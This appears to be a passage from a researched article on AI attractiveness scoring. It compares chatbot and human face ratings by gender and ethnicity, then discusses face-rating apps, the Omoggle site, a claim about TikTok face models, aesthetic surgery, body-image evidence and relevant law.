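In the London Set, the models made less difference between men and women than people did, and they rated Black faces higher relative to White ones. The differences that Grandas and colleagues report imply the following gaps on the 7-point scale, each adjusted for the other characteristics of the faces:

| Rater | Men compared with women | Black compared with White | West Asian compared with White |
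|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.65 | −0.27 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.3 | −0.22 | +0.17 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.22 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.12 | +0.09 | −0.28 |

The set includes only about 13 Black and 10 West Asian faces, so the estimates in the last two columns are rough. But all four models' ratings of Black faces shifted in the same direction relative to people's ratings, by 0.34 to 0.44 points.

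A general reluctance to give low scores could shrink such gaps by squeezing all ratings together. A simple model of a chatbot's score allows for this:

$$s_i = a + b\,t_i + d_{g(i)}$$

Here $t_i$ is people's average rating of face $i$, $a$ is general generosity, $b$ is below 1 if the chatbot uses a narrower range, and $d_{g(i)}$ is an adjustment for the face's group. If a narrower range alone had shrunk the gap between men and women from 0.65 to 0.22, $b$ would be about a third, and the penalty for age would also have shrunk by two thirds. People's ratings fell by 0.04 points for each year of a face's age. The models' ratings fell about as steeply, with only Grok's slope detectably flatter, so general politeness cannot be the whole explanation.

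Grandas and colleagues speculate that training on human feedback suppresses differences by gender and ethnicity but not by age. Alternatively, the models may have learned a different standard from the web. Evidence from web-trained image models makes this second explanation less likely for ethnicity. Wolfe and colleagues found that one version of Stable Diffusion drew White people as more attractive than Black people, and Alvero and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly all the generators they tested. This evidence is indirect, since generating a face is a different task from judging one.

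If feedback training evened out the ratings, it may have done so only for direct questions. Gulati and colleagues cite research in which such training reduced explicit bias much more than implicit bias. In *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), open vision-language models tended to link positive personality traits with lighter skin and negative ones with darker skin. So a model could give Black and White faces equal beauty scores and still favour lighter skin when asked about character.

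To separate the explanations, researchers could take an open model that is available both before and after feedback training. They would have both versions rate faces and choose the more attractive of two. (A model that does not yet follow instructions well can still provide a rating, because researchers can read off the probability it gives to each number.) The explanations predict different results:

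| Explanation | Gaps before feedback training | Gaps in choices between two faces after training | Ranking within each group after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web taught a different standard | Small | Small | Differs from people's |
| Training discouraged low scores in general | Large | Large | Like people's |
| Training evened out particular groups | Large | Probably small | Like people's |

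Researchers need to control the photographs as carefully as the training. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 artificial faces that differed in one attribute at a time. Smiling changed CLIP's judgements of character more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. If the women in a collection smile more than the men, a model's response to smiles could look like a preference for women. *StylisticBias* applies the same principle to six multimodal language models, with about 50 altered versions of each of 500 faces. To test whether models judge attractiveness as people do, people would also have to rate the altered faces.

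### Whose culture do the models follow?

The London ratings cannot show whose standards of beauty the models learned. The raters were mostly young and mostly female, and the dataset does not record their ethnicity or cultural background. Grandas and colleagues compared the models with subgroups of raters by age, sex and sexual orientation and found only small differences. The average of the four models had its highest rank correlation, 0.49, with women aged 17 to 22 who were attracted to both sexes, and its lowest, 0.40, with men aged 23 to 30 who were attracted to men.

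A better test would use panels that clearly disagree, such as the Indian and South African panels in the five-country study by Voegeli and colleagues. Researchers could have the models rate the same photographs and see which panel's ratings they match best. They could also prompt the models in several languages, because an answer in Hindi may draw on different captions from an answer in English.

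Kramer told Dolan that uploading a picture to ChatGPT can count as sharing it with a third party, which the terms of some face collections may forbid. Gulati and colleagues left out GPT-4 partly for this reason. Open models avoid the problem because researchers can run them on their own computers.

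## Where are attractiveness scores used, and what harm do they do?

Most people who receive an attractiveness score probably get it from a phone app or a website. Surgeons and livestreaming companies also have reasons to want such scores, but have published much less about how they use them.

| Use | Person scored | Who sees the score | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-rating apps | The user | The user, often only after paying | The products and treatments the app recommends |
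| Omoggle | Two strangers on live video | Both players and anyone watching a stream | Who wins, and each player's rank |
| Choosing photographs | The person in the photographs | That person | Which photograph to post |
| Livestream retouching (proposed) | The streamer | Possibly nobody | How the software alters the face |
| Aesthetic surgery | The patient | Researchers or the surgeon, sometimes the patient | How they judge an operation, and possibly how they plan one |

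### Face-rating apps

At least 26 apps in the Google and Apple stores rate a person's appearance from a photograph, according to The Sunday Telegraph's *Psychologists warn over dangerous online beauty trend*. Many are part of "looksmaxxing", an online movement, popular with teenage boys, to make oneself as attractive as possible. Two of the best known are Umax and LooksMax AI. *«У меня недостаточно хищный взгляд»* (Anna Kuletskaya, 2026), a Russian radio column, cites Vogue for more than 10 million downloads of each. *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days* (Austria, 2026) gives an estimate of 200,000 downloads of Umax in a single month. At that rate, Umax would take over four years to reach 10 million, so both figures can be right only if downloads were much higher in other months.

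Davis Austria, a nurse, tried both apps and a third called PSL. Before assessing anything, each showed examples of success: symmetrical faces with light eyes, fair skin and prominent bones. PSL then listed about 30 measurements, including the angle of the jaw and the ratio of the face's width to its height. Austria could not see a score without buying a subscription. Several apps gave Kuletskaya an average score of 7.7 but listed different flaws, her gaze in one and her chin in another. She then met a paywall too.

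These scores may not be predictions of a panel's opinion. The apps Austria tried came with no explanation of how their developers had defined or validated the result they were aiming for. A 7.7 could come from a network trained on ratings by unknown people, or from a formula based on whatever a programmer considered attractive. The App Store listing for another app, *Face Rating*, includes skin tone and hair colour among the traits evaluated, but no information about whose preferences the app applies.

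The developers also have a financial interest in finding flaws. The Sunday Telegraph found that some receive money from brands when a user clicks on a product that is supposed to fix one. Qoves, the British company behind the London Set comparison of chatbots, sells longer reports. Kuletskaya describes a journalist who paid $150 for a 12,000-word report. It called his face harmonious overall, but advised him to change his hairstyle and consider Botox, fillers and work on his chin. None of this proves that a developer has lowered scores to sell more, but users have no way to check.

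### Omoggle

Omoggle, a website that became popular in 2026, matches two strangers by live video, scans both faces and declares the one with the higher attractiveness score the winner, according to eSafety's *Omoggle*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator. Players gain or lose points in an Elo-style ranking and move between tiers with names such as "molecule", "normie" and "chad". Some broadcast their matches on Twitch, Kick or TikTok. Te Waha Nui's *Experts warn parents as Omoggle website appears in NZ schools* adds that the site has a global leaderboard and sells a full face report.

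Camera angle and lighting reportedly affect the scores. If one player's face scores 0.5 points higher than another's on average, and each player's scores vary randomly between scans with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scans has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} = 0.71$, and the player with the lower average wins about 24% of matches. These random effects average out over many matches, so a player's rank can become stable. But a poor webcam or a dark bedroom lowers a player's score in every scan, and more matches will not correct for that, so a stable rank is not evidence that the ranking reflects anyone's opinion of the players' faces.

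Omoggle sets a minimum age of 18, but visitors only have to click to confirm their age, according to a cyber security expert quoted in 103.5FM's *AI Determines “Who's The Fairest of Them All”*. The expert also said that viewers mock the losers and that children as young as 12 are affected. When Aftermath asked about a broad clause on user content in the site's terms, Omoggle replied that it needed the clause to display results, enforce rules and promote the site, and that it did not intend to sell personal data.

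### Photographs, livestreams and the TikTok claim

Facial beauty prediction models are best suited to helping people choose a photograph of themselves. Kalra and Peterson developed Photofeeler-D3 for this kind of task, using dating photographs. Only the order of one person's pictures matters, so an error that shifts all of that person's scores equally does no harm.

For livestreams, the evidence is mostly about possible uses of attractiveness scores. Li and colleagues write in the abstract of *FPEM*, their paper on the LiveBeauty dataset, that attractiveness prediction "could be widely applied" in live videos with retouching. For example, software could adjust a filter until the predicted rating stopped rising. The abstract does not describe a platform that already does this.

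The most serious claim about a large platform comes from Ayo Omolewa, a software engineer who wrote on X on 5 November 2026 that TikTok "scores how attractive you are" with models that run on the user's phone. He said he had extracted the models, converted them to run in a web browser, and found in tests a significant bias against darker skin and older faces, but his post gives no figures. TikTok has not publicly confirmed that the models exist or how they work, according to 24horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026).

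*A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024) supports part of the claim. West and colleagues traced how TikTok processed camera images on an Android phone. Whenever the camera was active, even without a filter, the app looked for faces, estimated each person's age and sex, and saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone. The analysis ran on ByteNN, the software Omolewa says he converted his models from. The messages the researchers intercepted contained the number and position of faces, an age and a value called "boy prob", but no attractiveness score. They tested version 32.1.5, more than two years before Omolewa's post, so a later version may differ.

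Even if the model exists, TikTok might use its output to set the strength of a beauty filter or to decide whose videos to recommend, or it might not use the output at all. Another engineer could check the claim by extracting the model from the same version of the app and tracing where the app sends its output, as West and colleagues did for age and sex.

### Aesthetic surgery

*The Evolution of Aesthetic Medicine*, a review, reports that researchers have used AI to measure changes in perceived attractiveness and age after facial surgery, and describes the use of this technology as limited but growing. Kumar and Varshney distinguish four possible tasks for AI: scoring a face, planning an operation, simulating the result and counselling the patient. They say that scoring is used mainly for research and that no standardised, validated model for judging faces exists yet.

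The main argument for using a model is consistency. Surgeons differ in taste and have an interest in the success of their own operations, while a fixed model gives the same photograph the same score every time. Whether that consistency is useful depends on how many patients the comparison includes. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors for the photographs before and after surgery have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the measured change has a standard deviation of

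$$\sigma_{\text{change}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The best RMSE on SCUT-FBP5500 is 0.238 on a 1-to-5 scale. If the errors in a patient's scores before and after surgery are unrelated, the measured change would typically be off by 0.34 points, or by 0.15 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Either error is too large to detect a small improvement in one patient. Averaged over 50 patients, the larger error shrinks to about 0.05, so a model can be useful for comparing surgical techniques.

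Averaging does not remove errors that affect all patients alike. If patients smile more in the photographs taken after surgery, the effect of the smile may be mistaken for an effect of the surgery. Kumar and Varshney describe a network trained on over 13,000 varied pictures from a dating site. Its scores depended partly on expression, and fine-tuning it on standardised portraits made them less variable.

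Kumar and Varshney worry most that software will steer patients towards one look. They cite systems that mark the broader nasal bridges common in Arab populations for "correction" and label fuller North African lips "disproportionate". Many Middle Eastern and North African patients want a finer nasal tip but want to keep the bridge's height, and patients who keep their ethnic features tend to be more satisfied. A program that simulates surgical results could even accidentally change a patient's apparent ethnicity.

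Software could make faces more alike even if every patient received individual advice. Take the simple rule from the section on culture, in which a face's appeal is $s(x) = a\cdot x - c\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $x$ lists its departures from the average. If surgeons make a small change of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score fastest, the new face is

$$x' = x + \eta\,(a - 2cx)$$

and the difference between any two patients becomes

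$$x_1' - x_2' = (1-2c\eta)(x_1-x_2)$$

If $2c\eta$ is 0.2, every difference between patients shrinks by a fifth. The advice varies because each patient starts with a different face, but it leads all of them towards the same one. A more accurate model would not prevent this, because even a perfect prediction of one panel's taste has a single highest-scoring face. If photographs of the altered faces later became training data, the next model could learn an even narrower standard. Kumar and Varshney call this feedback loop "performativity". They present all this as a risk, not as something researchers have already observed in patients.

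### The six-part framework

To reduce the risk, Kumar and Varshney propose a framework with six parts:

| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Data | At least seven ethnic groups, raters from varied backgrounds, and three checks on every synthetic image |
| Training | Adversarial debiasing and similar methods, and models that can adapt to regional tastes |
| Fairness tests | Results for each group and for combinations such as older women with darker skin |
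| Explanation | Heat maps and similar tools, always with review by clinicians who know the culture |
| Participation | A role for patients, clinicians, cultural consultants and ethicists from the start |
| Oversight | A responsible clinician, regular audits, and records of when doctors overrule the software |

In their framework, Kumar and Varshney suggest numerical targets, such as 80% approval by panels of regional experts and differences in accuracy of no more than 5% between groups. They offer these as starting points for debate, since nobody has validated them. They acknowledge that only one of the ten sources of bias they list has a remedy supported by studies of aesthetic evaluation. For six others, the evidence comes from fields such as face recognition, and the remedies for the remaining three are proposals without supporting evidence.

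When fairness measures conflict, the framework puts equal accuracy before equal average scores. This makes sense for a clinical tool, but the scores would still reflect the panel's taste, so the rules for raters matter a great deal. Those rules would be hard to apply. Raters whose scores differ from an expert panel's by more than 1 point on average, on a 10-point scale, would need more training. If the ratings of a face span more than 3 points, a culturally matched expert would decide its score.

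In MEBeauty, individual scores typically differ from a face's average by about two points. With that much variation, the highest and lowest of five ratings would be four to five points apart on average, so an expert would have to settle most of the labels. Training raters to judge by the standards of each face's own culture might narrow the spread. But Kumar and Varshney object to averaging because it hides real disagreement, and a single expert's decision would hide it too. Publishing the full distribution of ratings would preserve the disagreement.

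### Evidence on body image

There is little direct evidence about how receiving a score affects people. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) reports the warnings of Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, but acknowledges that no research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause people to exercise excessively or restrict food.

The closest measurements concern beauty filters. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a systematic review, includes two surveys by Garg and colleagues (2026) of 780 filter users in total. People whose filtered picture more closely matched their ideal self used filters more (β = 0.54, meaning that a match one standard deviation closer went with about half a standard deviation more use). The desire for ideal attractiveness was more weakly associated with use (β = 0.29). Each survey questioned people only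 once, so neither can show whether filters make people unhappy with their looks or people already unhappy with their looks use filters. The effects of scoring apps could also be quite different, because a filter shows users an improved face while an app grades the face they have.

A randomised experiment could test scores directly. One group of adults would receive a score described as coming from AI, another would receive the same scores described as the average of human ratings, and a third would get comments on the lighting of their photographs. Comparing the first two groups would test Branley-Bell's suggestion that people take a "4" from a computer as a scientific result but a rude remark as one person's opinion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations in body satisfaction, each group would need about

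$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people, or 392 for a small effect of 0.2. For ethical reasons, researchers would probably have to exclude teenagers and people with eating disorders, the groups that clinicians worry about most.

Austria writes that the psychiatrist Gene Beresin reports a sharp increase in boys whose preoccupation with their looks leads to eating disorders or body dysmorphia, an obsession with imagined or minor flaws. In *Looksmaxxing isn't just a TikTok trend*, the clinical social worker Jordyn Tovey points out that many looksmaxxing behaviours are also symptoms of eating disorders. Child Mind Institute's *Looksmaxxing and Its Impact on Boys* warns that the harsh criticism and comparison in looksmaxxing content can worsen depression and social anxiety. Behounek (2026), in *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?*, mentions growth hormones and "bone smashing", hitting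 one's face with hard objects to reshape it. Bone smashing can cause serious injury, and no scientific evidence shows that it improves anyone's appearance.

These reports show that some young people come to serious harm, but not that a score caused it. Clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell, and a boy who is already anxious about his face may be more likely to download a rating app. Looksmaxxing also includes forums, influencers and videos, so a clinician cannot easily tell how much the score contributed. The warnings are still a good reason for caution, because the possible injuries are severe and a teenager loses little by not having a score.

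Some objections do not depend on measured effects. An app that presents an undocumented formula as a measurement misleads its users even if none become ill. Austria notes that health workers trust a depression questionnaire only after researchers have checked that it measures depression and works across different groups. Austria finds no such checks behind the apps' scores. Public contests also humiliate people. Branley-Bell fears that abusive partners could use a low score to put someone down, although The Korea Times says there is no direct evidence of this yet.

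One advantage of an app is that someone choosing between two photographs or haircuts can get private feedback without the embarrassment of asking friends or strangers. But even an accurate prediction of a panel's average rating is a poor guide to what one particular person thinks. Privacy also depends on where the app processes the photograph. Omolewa says that his tool does this in the browser and does not send pictures to his servers, whereas users of an app that uploads photographs have to trust the company.

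### What the law covers

Regulators do not treat beauty scores as a separate category of harmful content, according to The Korea Times, so the relevant rules are general ones. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but the list does not include attractiveness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, but a beauty score can be computed without identifying anyone. The regulation also requires a parent's consent for children under 16 when an online service relies on consent to process their data, though member states can lower this age to 13.

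In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent when a service is aimed at children under 13 or knowingly collects their data, so it does not cover a 15-year-old. Texas has moved to require age checks before minors download apps. Austria wants a federal law that would make developers disclose how an attractiveness score works, how they validated it and whose faces they used to build it. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive, and requires a parent's consent to process those children's data. None of these laws or proposals would make developers disclose whose opinions a score predicts.

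Medical software faces different rules, and Kumar and Varshney advise developers to follow the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for software that counts as a medical device. They acknowledge that most aesthetic AI tools are commercial products that no hospital oversees. For these, they suggest that regulators require public disclosure of which parts of their own framework each product meets, because voluntary adoption would not be enough.

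Stricter age limits would also need a reliable way to check age, but estimating age from the face can fail badly for children. West and colleagues tested TikTok's model on 44,903 FairFace photographs displayed on a screen. For children aged two or under, its median estimate was 13 years.
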